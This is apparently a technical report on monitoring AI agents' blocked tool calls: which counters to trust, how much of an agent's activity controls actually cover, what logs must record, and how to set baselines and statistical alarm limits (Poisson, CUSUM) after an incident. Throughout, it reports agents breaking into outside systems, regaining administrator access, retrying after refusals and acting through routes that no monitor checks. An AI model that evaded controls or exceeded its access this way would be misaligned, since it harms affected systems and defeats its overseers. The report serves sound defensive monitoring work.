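The number of overrides, where someone reverses a block, is more informative than the number of blocks. If staff reverse eight out of ten blocks under one rule, the rule is probably too broad. But they may also be reversing blocks because they are in a hurry, particularly after an incident has slowed everyone's work, so a second person should look at some of the overrides before anyone relaxes the rule.

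Disagreement between reviewers can show that a rule is unclear, but the raw agreement rate is easy to misread. Two reviewers who each approve 97% of calls at random will agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). A better measure is how often both reviewers refused a call that at least one of them refused. Reviewers choosing at random would both refuse 1.5% of those calls, and careful reviewers should do far better.

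Even real agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that they are right. In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, and their agreement scored 0.877 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic check differed from their majority on 18 runs. Gurram compared those runs with what the tools should have returned. This supported the check in 16 cases, the people in none, and neither clearly in the other two. The people had judged the answers against a description of the task, without the correct values, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Staff who approve calls from a one-line summary are in much the same position.

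Violations found later in allowed actions are the most direct evidence of what a control has missed. The main difficulty is deciding which actions to review. If a team reads 100 sessions because they looked suspicious and finds violations in 5 of them, it can't conclude that 5% of all sessions contain one, because it didn't choose the sessions at random.

Trends also depend on whether violations are charted by date of discovery or date of action. OpenAI recorded the June Medicare breach on 12 August, so a chart by date of discovery would show it in August, after the July repairs. A chart by date of action would correctly show it in June, but the latest week will nearly always look best because reviewers have had the least time to find violations in it. Tighter rules can also raise the count if reviewers apply them to actions that were permitted at the time.

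### Whether the control is still working

The other counters can all fall because a control has stopped working. Splunk's *Monitor security risks*, the documentation for a monitoring product, says that "No detected risks" may appear because nobody has connected the application to the security service, or because the check failed to run. An operator could easily take the message to mean that the check ran and found no risks.

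Missing decision records are easy to count if the tools keep their own logs. If the invented fleet's tools log 40,000 calls in a day and the enforcement point logs 39,600 decisions, 400 calls have no recorded check. That is more than three times the day's 120 blocks, and any of the 400 could have been a violation. Elastic has a ready-made rule for a similar gap, which looks for users who call a model without guardrails.

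Errors in the policy engine, the part of the enforcement point that evaluates the rules, can raise or lower the block count. When the engine crashes, some systems refuse every call, so blocks rise even though the agents are behaving as usual. Others let every call through, so blocks fall while the rules aren't being enforced.

Coverage is harder to measure because it requires a record of actions that the control never saw. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to do this. They listed 15 routes by which an agent can act, including several that are not ordinary tool calls, such as scheduling a job for later or starting a process that keeps running after the call ends. They then worked out which routes a control could check from eight arrangements, ranging from no control at all to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles requests to open files or use the network. Four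 of the eight show the pattern:

| Where the control sits | Routes checked, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for tool requests sent over HTTP, the web's standard protocol | 1 | The full request |
| A gateway that carries all requests to tool servers | 3 | The full request |
| The agent's own software, through its permission settings | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
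| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but no tool or session |

Some arrangements can check a few more routes if the operator sets them up to do so, but every arrangement outside the kernel still misses the same five of the 15 routes. Kernel monitoring covers nearly everything, but its records don't show which session an action belonged to, so counting blocked sessions requires a second source.

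The researchers tested this analysis by running the same 15 actions under each arrangement. A script replayed the actions, so no model was choosing them, and a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. Seven were ordinary tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections directly. When the agent's software had both permission checks and a gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. Coverage was therefore 47%, but a dashboard built only from the decision log would have shown a check for every call in the log.

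By contrast, ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, checked seven of the eight direct actions and none of the tool calls. That is far fewer actions than a kernel control could check, according to the analysis. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues ran them separately.

They also tested a gateway alongside a filter that blocks direct network connections. The filter stopped both attempted connections, but the gateway logged no decision about either. An operator who counts blocks only at the gateway would miss those attempts, so the count also has to include blocks from the filter's log.

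The experiment tested only four of the 15 routes, and the figures for the other 11 come from analysis. Fifteen scripted actions also can't show how often real agents use unchecked routes, so a live system's coverage could be far higher or lower than 47%.

Before each run, the researchers sent one test action that the policy had to refuse, and they continued only if the control refused it and the refusal appeared in the log. Any operator could benefit from sending such a test action every hour. A missing refusal would mean that the control was disconnected, the policy engine had failed or the log was broken. The team would need to label the test actions and leave them out of the block count.

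### What the log has to record

These counters need a record of every checked call, including the allowed ones, because most of the denominators depend on them. Each record should identify the agent, session, model version, policy version, rule, target, decision and reason. It also needs the time, the credential used and the name of anyone who approved the call. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends a similar list, including the target system and whether a person approved the call. It also advises logging changes to permissions, models and policies.

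OpenTelemetry, the most widely used open standard for this kind of record, covers only part of the list. As of April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* had fields for recording a tool's name, the call's identifier and any error, but none for a policy decision. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) argues that this omission is deliberate, because a standard verdict would need a standard policy and every organisation's policy is different. Kovrr sells software to fill the gap, but its account fits the published fields. The standard is also still changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the AI conventions moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August.

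Other documents fill some of the gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page has a field for the agent's identity, and its *Security rule* page has one for the name of a rule. Axiom's *manual instrumentation*, a guide from a logging company, lists a conversation identifier that can identify the session. For the decision itself, operators have to rely on particular products. Microsoft records each guardrail check separately, with the decision and an optional reason, and recommends attaching this record to that of the action the check protects. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software takes a simpler approach and sets a marker when a guardrail has blocked a request.

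| Field | Why the counters need it | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent identity** | To compare agents of the same kind | OpenTelemetry |
| **Session** | To separate one loop from many sessions | OpenTelemetry, as a conversation identifier |
| **Model version** | To see whether a change followed a model update | OpenTelemetry, in records of model calls |
| **Policy version** | To see whether a change followed a new rule | Microsoft, optional |
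| **Rule** | To count blocks rule by rule | OpenTelemetry's general security fields; Microsoft, optional |
| **Target** | To link attempts at the same goal | OpenTelemetry, within the call's arguments, which are off by default |
| **Decision** | To separate blocks from errors | Microsoft and NVIDIA |
| **Reason** | To judge whether the block was right | Microsoft, optional |

The target is the field most likely to be missing. OpenTelemetry leaves out a call's arguments by default because they may contain sensitive information, but without them nobody can link the refused database command to the script that came next. For prompts that are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a redacted version or a hash, which is a fixed code calculated from the text. A hash could work for targets too, but only if the operator applies it to the name of the table or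 file, because a hash of the whole command would change with every small rewording.

Some logging systems keep only a sample of records to save money. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but if only three refusals matter, a system that keeps one record in ten will probably lose all of them. Logging systems should keep every block and the calls that follow it, and the totals for allowed calls should come from a full count.

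### Ranking the counters

This order suits a team that wants to know whether its repair has worked. Staff on call would put further attempts and first use at the top, because violations found later come to light too late for them to act. "Evidence" in the last column means that a test or a documented incident supports the counter's place, but the comparison between counters is still a judgement. The list leaves out ordinary tool errors, which belong with the maintenance figures.

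| Place | Counter | Reason for its place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Health of the control** | A broken control makes the other counts look better | Evidence: in one arrangement that Toyoda and colleagues tested, 8 of 15 actions escaped every check |
| 2 | **Violations found later** | They show directly what the control let through | Evidence: OpenAI and Anthropic found serious break-ins only by reviewing past runs |
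| 3 | **Further attempts after a block** | They show whether an agent accepts a limit | Mostly reasoning, with support from the Medicare case |
| 4 | **First use** | It can reveal a successful bypass that produced no block | Mostly reasoning, with support from OpenAI's package service |
| 5 | **Blocks by rule and severity** | They make a few unusual refusals visible | Reasoning |
| 6 | **Block rate and blocked sessions** | They show the scale and spread of a change, but not its cause | Reasoning and arithmetic |
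| 7 | **Human decisions** | They measure the reviewers as much as the agents | Evidence: most testers approved a dangerous command, and Gurram's annotators agreed on wrong labels |

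## What baseline should a team use once the incident has changed the system?

A counter is of little use without a baseline to compare it with. The average from before the incident, which is 120 blocks a day for the invented fleet, is a poor baseline because the system has since changed. That average may also have been misleading at the time.

### Why the old average fails

The earlier period may contain the incident itself. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file of their own to the package service on 20 April 2026, three months before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A baseline averaged over May and June would have included misbehaviour as part of normal activity. Suppose 30 of the fleet's 120 daily blocks came from misbehaviour that nobody had noticed. Once a repair stops it, the normal count falls to 90, and a new problem could add 30 blocks a day without raising the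 total above the old average.

A contaminated baseline can still help reveal an attack. *Cyber Anomaly Detection Using Graph-node Role-dynamics* (2018) points out that if a detector has learned an attack as normal, the attack's later disappearance is itself an anomaly. If the fleet's blocks fall from 120 to 90 after a repair, with the same traffic and rules, someone should review the 30 that disappeared.

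New rules, narrower permissions and lower traffic also change the number of blocked actions, and dividing by the number of calls doesn't fully correct for that. Suppose research agents make 4,000 of the fleet's 40,000 daily calls but cause 60 of its 120 daily blocks, and the operator pauses them. The remaining agents should produce 60 blocks on 36,000 calls, or 0.17%. If the fleet's block rate instead stays at 0.3%, it looks unchanged, but the remaining agents' daily blocks have risen from 60 to 108.

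Some counts can't serve as a baseline because the component they measured is gone. OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment after the incident, so the service's refusals in June could not be a baseline for August.

A new model or prompt can matter more than any of this. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, that rate could drop to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the Codex product's instructions and software. A team that changed its prompt and rules in the same week could see attempts almost disappear and wrongly credit the rules.

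### Four possible baselines

Policy replay and a rolling window are two of the four reasonable replacements for the old average. Policy replay runs recorded tool calls through a new policy to see what it would have blocked. A rolling window averages the most recent days and moves forward each day.

| Baseline | Strength | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean earlier period** | It records how the team's own agents really behaved | It may not be clean, and it predates the changes |
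| **Policy replay** | It isolates the effect of new rules | It can't show how agents react to a refusal |
| **Comparable group of unaffected agents** | It faces the same rules in the same week | It may share the problem |
| **Rolling window** | It keeps up with ordinary change | It can absorb a slow attack |

### Finding a clean period

Researchers who train attack detectors also need clean data. *TFLAG* (2025) trains its detector to learn normal computer activity from days without attacks, and it also leaves out the days next to an attack. That margin is sensible because the start of an attack is hard to date. But the attacks in those logs were already marked, whereas an operator has to mark its own logs, often before the investigation has finished.

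*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says attack data can enter a supposedly normal archive through missing labels, misaligned event windows, and careless merging of exported data. All of these could easily happen with agent logs. The Medicare breach fell on 18 June in one time zone and 19 June in another, so a team that merged logs from both could delete the wrong hours. Labels can also be wrong. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that some OpenAI alerts were mistaken for failed attempts to reach outside services because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, although the requests had gone out.

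The clean period also tends to move earlier as an investigation proceeds. On 6 July, a team at OpenAI might reasonably have chosen early June, before the first alert. On present evidence, it would have to choose a period before 20 April. Even that date rests on OpenAI's own investigation, because the company asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An earlier period is less likely to be contaminated but also less like the present. The team should record the dates it used and recalculate the baseline whenever investigators revise the start of the incident.

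### What a policy replay can predict

A replay starts with the recorded calls from the clean period. The team should first run them through the old policy, which ought to reproduce the logged decisions. If it doesn't, the records lack something that the policy depends on. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks each tool call against formally written rules, and its replay reproduced all 7,720 decisions from the live runs. The team then runs the same calls through the new policy and counts the extra refusals. Suppose the fleet's replay shows that a new rule would have blocked 200 more calls a day.

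A replay can also expose a badly written rule before it stops anyone's work. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. One draft rule would have stopped a shop's customer-service agents from looking up customers before verifying their identity, but the agents needed the lookup to verify it. The software caught the mistake, and a replay of one ordinary day would have caught it too, because the rule would have blocked the first step of almost every conversation.

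A baseline depends on how often the control blocks ordinary work, and replaying sessions from the incident doesn't measure that. OpenAI ran its auto-review system on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That result is a good reason to use auto-review, but it doesn't give a team a baseline.

Replay also undercounts blocks when a rule depends on facts that aren't in the log. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 runs recorded without a guard and found 13 calls that lacked authority. When they ran the same tasks twice with the guard on, it stopped 572 such calls, or about 286 per 1,390 runs. Retries explain some of the gap, but more than half of the 572 calls were changes the customer hadn't confirmed, and the replay couldn't check for consent. An operator that adds a confirmation rule after an incident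 should expect its replay to miss many of the blocks.

### From 120 blocks a day to 420

Even with complete records, a replay can't show retries. In the recorded session the call went through and the agent moved on, so the log contains no reaction to a refusal. The team has to estimate it. If one blocked attempt in three leads to another blocked attempt, the 200 new refusals lead to about 67 more, those lead to about 22 more, and so on:

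200 + 200/3 + 200/9 + … = 200/(1 − 1/3) = 300

The old rules still produce their 120 blocks, which already include retries, so the expected total is 120 + 300 = 420 a day. A team that kept 120 as its baseline would see 3.5 times as many blocks as it expected and might start looking for an attacker. Relying on the replay alone would give an expected total of 320, leaving 100 blocks a day unexplained.

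One in three is an assumption, but measurements by Sankar and colleagues suggest it is realistic. They tested five fairly small models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. When the guard told agents only that a call had not run, it blocked 983 calls for 620 distinct actions, so 37% of the blocks were repeats. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, it blocked 719 calls for 526 distinct actions, and 27% were repeats. For the fleet, those shares would give totals of about 437 and 393.

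Individual models varied more, from 1.2 blocked calls per action for the least repetitive to 1.9 for the most, which would put the fleet's total between about 370 and 500. These models were working on a benchmark, so an operator needs a figure from its own agents.

A team also needs a new baseline whenever it changes the model or the prompt. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied tool calls that time out, rather than ones that are refused. When the prompt listed retrying as the first option, two of OpenAI's models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often in one set of tests. If the order of a list can have that effect, a new model or a rewritten prompt could easily change how often agents retry after a block.

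Limiting retries lowers the total only slightly at this rate. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that allows at most two retries, which would turn the 200 refusals into about 289 instead of 300. The limit has a larger effect on agents that retry more often. If nine in ten blocked attempts led to another, 200 refusals would become 2,000 without the limit and 542 with it.

A policy can also block a retry after allowing the original call. In an airline case from *NOMOS*, a booking failed because of a data-format error, and the agent retried without asking the customer again. The software blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. Under such a rule, a rise in ordinary tool errors will increase the number of policy blocks.

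The calculation treats the 200 calls as separate first attempts. If an agent made the same call five times in a recorded session because it worked each time, a replay counts five refusals, but a live agent might have given up after the first. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues counted only the first call the guard would stop in each run, since the recorded and guarded runs are the same up to that point. An operator can do the same and apply its retry rate only to first refusals.

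The cleanest way to measure retries is to turn the rule on for a random tenth of sessions. The fleet would then produce about 20 first refusals a day, enough for a rough estimate after ten days. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that can refuse a call, ask for consent or only log it. A log-only trial would show how often the rule matches current traffic, but it can't measure retries because it refuses no calls for agents to retry.

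If the new rule closes the weakness behind the incident, the team should enforce it on every agent rather than leave nine-tenths of them vulnerable, and estimate the retry rate from the first few days. The original problem may still be present then, so someone should read a sample of the repeated attempts before the team accepts the estimate.

### Agents that the incident did not touch

A comparable group consists of agents that do similar work under the same rules but had no part in the incident. The same holidays, busy periods and new rules affect both this group and the agents involved in the incident, so the team doesn't need to estimate those effects separately.

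The two groups will rarely start with the same block rate, so the team should compare how much each rate has changed. If the affected agents go from 0.3% to 0.6% and the others from 0.2% to 0.4%, both rates have doubled, and the new rules probably explain the increase. If the others stay at 0.2%, the rules are unlikely to explain the affected agents' increase, provided the rules apply to the same kinds of call in both groups.

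Deciding which agents are unaffected is harder. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident, but it later found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. A little-used version like that could easily have ended up in a comparison group. Agents running a different model can also be affected. On 19 July, such agents found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents that share a service, a memory store or a set of web pages with the affected ones therefore make a poor comparison group. If the same planted instruction reaches both groups, both rates will rise and the comparison will hide the attack.

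An operator can make a cleaner comparison with fixed test tasks. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends scheduled "canary" evaluations to detect changes in behaviour after a model update. If the old and new models attempt the same tasks under the same policy, a difference in blocked actions probably comes from the model. But these tests reveal only behaviour that their tasks provoke.

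### Weekly and monthly windows

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* gives the most specific advice on baseline windows. It suggests collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent's baseline. It then recommends a weekly rolling window for agents under active development and a window of a month or longer for stable ones.

AWS prefers rolling windows because a frozen baseline will eventually flag every day as unusual. Suppose the fleet's baseline is frozen at 420 blocks a day, and staff give the agents more work, so that the daily count of harmless blocks rises by 10 each week. After 12 weeks, a normal day has 540 blocks. Unless the alert threshold is very high, the team will get an alert every day, and people will stop reading the alerts.

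A rolling window has the opposite weakness, because a slow attack raises the baseline too. Suppose the harmless count stays at 420, but an attacker causes two more blocks each day than the day before. After 60 days the count is also 540. The average of the previous seven days is 532, so the latest count is only 8 above its baseline, and the gap was never larger. With a 28-day window, the count would be 29 above. The longer window makes the attack more visible but takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change.

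AWS's advice suits ordinary operation better than the weeks after an incident. With the weekly window, a returning problem would become part of the baseline after only a week, even though an operator that is changing its rules every few days would seem to need a window that short. OpenAI's agents misused the package service for months, long enough to fill a monthly window too.

A sensible compromise is to keep both a rolling window and a frozen reference. The team uses the rolling window to spot sudden changes, and once a week someone compares its average with the frozen reference. In the example, that person would see a rise of about 110 blocks and would have to find recorded changes that explain it. The rolling window should exclude days that investigators have linked to misbehaviour, however recent they are.

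### Separate baselines for different agents

A single baseline for the whole fleet can hide a change in one part of it. Segmentation means keeping separate baselines, for example by agent, task, model version and policy version. AWS's warning that generic thresholds don't suit every agent applies to baselines too.

Time of day can matter as much. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested attack detection in a simulated company network where backup traffic at night ran at about 30 times its daytime level. A baseline that did not account for the hour produced ten false alerts, all during the backups, and found only 2 of 14 abnormal spikes in data copying. An agent that compiles reports every night could cause the same errors when a team monitors the number of blocked actions.

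Ordinary activity can also hide refusals. In one test, the *TFLAG* detector missed the last stage of an attack, when the attacker tried and failed to perform privileged operations on files. Normal activity dominated that period, so the detector classified it as harmless. A separate count of privileged operations would have made those failed attempts easier to see.

A team should also keep a separate baseline for the seriousness of violations, because the total rate can stay flat while serious violations increase. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the more significant kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

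Segmentation leaves little data in each group. With five kinds of agent, four kinds of task, two model versions and three policy versions, the fleet has 120 possible groups, so its original 120 daily blocks would average one per group. A rise from one block to three in a group could easily be chance.

Pooling is a partial remedy. The team estimates a small group's normal rate from a mixture of the group's own history and that of similar agents:

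estimated rate = (group's blocks + *k* × pooled rate) / (group's calls + *k*)

Here *k* is the weight the team gives to similar agents, measured in calls. Suppose a new agent has made 500 calls with 5 blocks, a rate of 1%, while similar agents average 0.3%. With *k* set at 2,000, the estimate is (5 + 6)/2,500, or 0.44%. If the agent still has a 1% rate after 20,000 calls, the estimate rises to 0.94%, because its own record now counts for more than the similar agents' average. The choice of *k* is partly a judgement, and it should be smaller when similar agents differ widely.

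Pooling data across agents suits the baseline but not the current count, because blending today's blocks with those of other agents will make a serious problem in one small group look closer to the average. The team can also watch larger groups alongside the small ones, an old practice in computer security. NIDES, an early intrusion detector from the research institute SRI, kept profiles for individual users, groups, remote computers and the whole system.

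If there isn't enough data to split the baseline every way, the team should split it by policy version first, because a new rule changes the count even if the agents behave the same. Agent type should probably come next. If the operator introduces a new model and a new policy for every agent on the same day, segmentation can't separate their effects, so it helps to introduce them a few days apart unless safety requires both at once.

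### When to restart the baseline

A team should restart a baseline when it knows of a change that affects what the counter measures, such as a new rule, model, prompt, set of permissions or logging method. A rise in the count alone is not a reason to restart, because the new baseline may then include the problem the team is trying to detect.

A team can have a good reason to restart its baseline and still do it at a bad time. The return of OpenAI's cyber evaluations on 7 July would have been a natural moment to restart, but the first week of new data would have come largely from the incident.

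A prediction made before the restart can help the team avoid accepting an unusual first week as the baseline. The fleet's team expects 420 blocks a day, based on the replay and the retry estimate. If the first week averages 430, the prediction was about right. If it averages 600, the team should investigate the extra 180 blocks a day before using that week as a baseline. Agents may be retrying more than expected, but the team shouldn't assume so.

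The baseline needs a second restart when temporary measures end, and operators easily forget these measures. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives the examples of a guardrail setting that someone changed during an incident and an experimental override that nobody reversed. Either can leave agents running under different rules from the ones the team thinks it is measuring.

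Each time a team restarts the baseline, it should record the time, the reason, the approver, the model and policy versions, the old and new baselines, and the predicted count. It should also keep the old data. Without such a record, a series of small, reasonable restarts can hide a large change. If a team restarts ten times and each new baseline is 5% higher than the last, the normal count rises from 420 to 684 blocks a day. With the full record, a reviewer can ask which of the ten changes account for the extra 264.

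## How large must a rise be before it is more than chance?

With a baseline of 420 blocks a day, some days will have 400 and others 440 even when nothing is wrong. The team therefore needs a limit above which it stops attributing a rise to chance.

### The simplest limit

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a fixed period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, as Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) explains, so its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is the square root of the mean. For 420 blocks that is about 20.5. A common rule in quality control sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean:

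420 + 3 × √420 ≈ 481

If the model is right, chance alone will push the count above 481 about once in 600 days.

The operator has to recalculate the limit when traffic changes. If they pause half the fleet and expect 210 blocks a day, the limit is about 253. Passing it takes a 21% rise, compared with 15% for the whole fleet, because smaller counts vary more in proportion to their size.

If blocks followed the Poisson model, this limit would be sensitive enough to be useful. With 60 extra forbidden attempts a day, the average would rise to 480 and the count would pass 481 on nearly half of all days. But real blocks vary much more than the model predicts.

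### Blocked actions come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that one block doesn't make another more likely, but a refused agent often tries again. A refusal can also cause later calls to fail. In medical tests by Sankar and colleagues, the guard refused to register the patient, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist.

Two other sets of tests show how much denied calls bunch together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 93 denied calls in airline customer-service tests, all of them in 68 of the 600 trials. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written to trick a payment agent. In one set-up, where the instructions told the model to try a payment it had no permission to make, 4,960 runs produced 9,385 denied calls, or almost two per run. Uchibeke's company makes the software that denied the calls but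 has no obvious reason to exaggerate the retries.

A team can estimate the effect of clustering from one day's log. If sessions act independently, the variance is larger than the mean by this factor:

(sum of each session's blocks squared) / (total blocks)

Suppose five or six sessions a day each reach 20 blocks, the point at which Claude Code stops and asks the user, and every other block is alone in its session. The factor is then about six. The limit becomes:

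420 + 3 × √(6 × 420) ≈ 571

A team that kept the limit of 481 would get a false alarm on about one day in nine. With the correct limit of 571, the team would take three or four weeks on average to notice the 60 extra attempts a day.

Counting sessions with at least one block recovers most of the lost sensitivity. In this example there are about 315 such sessions a day, and the limit is about 368. One extra blocked attempt in each of 60 otherwise clean sessions would raise the average to 375, so the count would pass the limit on most days. The team would still need a separate check for long loops, because a session with 100 blocks adds only one to this count.

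Blocks in different sessions can also share a cause. When Uchibeke replayed attacks with no control in place, 140 payments went to forbidden recipients. Because the replay sent the same attack to several models, these payments came from only 24 of the 790 original conversations with attackers, and one conversation accounted for 67 of them. Similarly, a web page with planted instructions could cause blocks in several of an operator's sessions.

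Shared causes also weaken the evidence from a count of zero. No forbidden payments went through in 69,297 runs with the control in place. If the runs were independent, the true rate would very probably be below 0.0043%. Uchibeke more cautiously treats the 790 conversations as the independent units, which gives an upper bound of 0.38%, almost 90 times higher.

A team can't detect shared causes from the sum over one day's sessions, so it should also compare the variance of its daily counts with their mean over the clean period. If the variance is larger than the mean, the counts are overdispersed. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) describes the same problem in medical data, where patients in one group share conditions that make their results alike. Four weeks of counts give only a rough estimate of the ratio of variance to mean, and a true ratio of six could easily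 come out as 4.5 or 7.5. The higher figure is safer for a limit that wakes someone at night, and the lower one for a limit that only adds a session to the next day's reading.

### Rare events and many counters

Severe events, such as an attempt to read stored credentials, need their own limits, because a few of them would disappear in a total of 420. The three-standard-deviation rule is unreliable for small counts, so it is better to calculate the probabilities directly. If the team expects one event a day, the Poisson probability of four or more is:

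1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

A counter with a 0.019 chance of a false alarm each day produces one about every 53 days, which most teams could tolerate. If a team keeps 50 such counters, one for each combination of severe rule and type of agent, together they would produce about one false alarm a day (50 × 0.019 = 0.95). If the counters are independent, at least one would go off on 62% of days.

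To hold false alarms to about one a month across 50 counters, each counter can have a false-alarm probability of only about 1 in 1,500 a day. A threshold of five events is too low, because a counter would reach it by chance with probability 0.0037 a day. For six events the probability is 0.0006, so the 50 counters together would give a false alarm about every 34 days. But if one counter's true rate doubled from one event a day to two, it would take 60 days on average to reach six in a single day.

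Checking one counter many times raises the chance of a false alarm, much as keeping many counters does. A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, but a dashboard that reruns the test with every new event checks hundreds of times. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on scores from a language model that grades other models' answers. A standard test on a rolling window, repeated at every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, and in 67% of such runs on a second dataset.

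Li's remedy is a test that stays valid however often the team checks the results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proposes a similar test for the rate of unsafe events in deployed agents. In a simplified version, the team starts a score at 1 and updates it after each session by comparing how well two rates explain the result. If the normal rate is one event a day and the suspected rate is two, each event doubles the score, and each day's traffic divides it by about 2.7. If the true rate stays at or below one a day, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Counts of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 events on five successive days bring the score to about 28, so an alarm set at 20 would go off on the fifth day.

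The guarantee doesn't require sessions to be independent, but it fails if the normal rate is sometimes higher than the team assumed, for example on busy days. The simple score also falls during a quiet period. After 30 normal days it would be about 0.0001, so a new problem could take a month, instead of about a week, to raise it to 20.

### Small rises that last

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids that problem because it can't fall below zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day the team adds the new count to a running sum and subtracts a fixed amount, *k*:

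S today = max(0, S yesterday + count − *k*)

The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen limit. The subtraction is necessary because a plain running total of differences from the average wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*.

To detect a rise from a normal rate *a* to a higher rate *b*, the team should set *k* to (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). For a rise from one event a day to two, *k* is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. A day with two or more events then raises S because it fits the higher rate better, and a day with one or none lowers it.

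The same five counts show how the sum works:

| Day | Count | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.8 |

With an illustrative limit of 4, the alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no day came near six events.

The team has to calibrate the limit rather than assume that 4 is right. One way is to draw days at random from the clean period, string them together into thousands of artificial histories, and run the CUSUM on each with several limits. The team then picks the lowest limit that gives an acceptable average time between false alarms. Drawing whole days preserves the clustering within each day but loses any clustering across days.

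If the counts are Poisson, software can find the limit directly. Knoth's *pois.cusum.crit* documents a free function that returns the smallest limit for a chosen average time between false alarms. With *k* rounded up to 1.5, a limit of 4 gives one false alarm about every 184 days. That is comfortable for a single counter, but 50 counters would together produce one about every four days. Raising the limit to 7 reduces this to about one every 39 days.

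After a repair, the team can start the sum partway to the limit instead of at zero, because the problem may still be present on the first day. The documentation for JMP, a statistics program, calls this a fast initial response and cites 1982 work on it by Lucas and Crosier. The method makes sense for the weeks after an incident, though it will cause more false alarms at the start.

### Choosing between the rules

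The table compares rules for 50 counters, each with an expected rate of one event a day. It assumes Poisson counts and 45 minutes of a reviewer's time for each false alarm. The last column shows how long each rule takes on average to detect that one counter's rate has doubled. The CUSUM rows use a *k* of 1.5.

| Rule | False alarms in 30 days | Reviewers' hours | Days to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
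| Three or more in a day | 120 | 90 | 3 |
| Four or more in a day | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Five or more in a day | 5.5 | 4 | 19 |
| Six or more in a day | 0.9 | 0.7 | 60 |
| Sixteen or more in a week | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21 |
| CUSUM above 4 | 8 | 6 | 8.5 |
| CUSUM above 7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 14 |

The CUSUM with a limit of 7 is better than a daily limit of 6 for detecting a small, lasting rise. It gives about as many false alarms but finds the doubling in two weeks instead of two months. A weekly total does nearly as well and is easier to explain to whoever is on call, so a small team might reasonably prefer it.

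Daily limits are better for sudden jumps. If the rate jumps to ten a day, a limit of six will catch it on the first day 93% of the time. A CUSUM that starts from zero with a limit of 7 will do so 67% of the time, and a weekly total may not show it until the end of the week. Running the daily limit of six alongside the CUSUM produces fewer than two false alarms a month, which seems acceptable for detecting both sudden and gradual rises.

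For events much rarer than one a day, the time between events is more informative than a daily count, which is nearly always zero. Suppose an event normally occurs once a month, and the team sets an alarm to go off when any event is followed by two more within seven days. At the normal rate, this would happen by chance after about 1 event in 43, causing a false alarm roughly once every three and a half years. If the event began to happen daily, the alarm would typically go off within three days.

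JMP's *Control Charts for Attribute Data* describes a chart of these gaps between events, on which a run of short gaps indicates a rising rate. Three gaps in its example are zero because the data record only whole days, so an operator should use exact times. The operator should also count only the first event in each session, because otherwise a single retry will look like a sudden rise.

Engineers who keep websites running normally set alerts over several time windows. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging someone if a service uses 2% of its monthly error allowance in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day if it uses 10% in three days.

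Counting blocked actions by the hour, day and week helps catch both sudden bursts and slow rises. The expected rate across the fleet is about 17.5 blocks an hour, or 420 a day. If one agent made 100 extra refused calls in an hour, the day's total would be only about 520, below the limit of 571, but that hour's total would be about 117. Sixty extra attempts a day, spread evenly, would add only 2.5 an hour, too few to notice in the hourly count. Over a week, they would raise the total from 2,940 to 3,360, just above a weekly limit of about 3,338.

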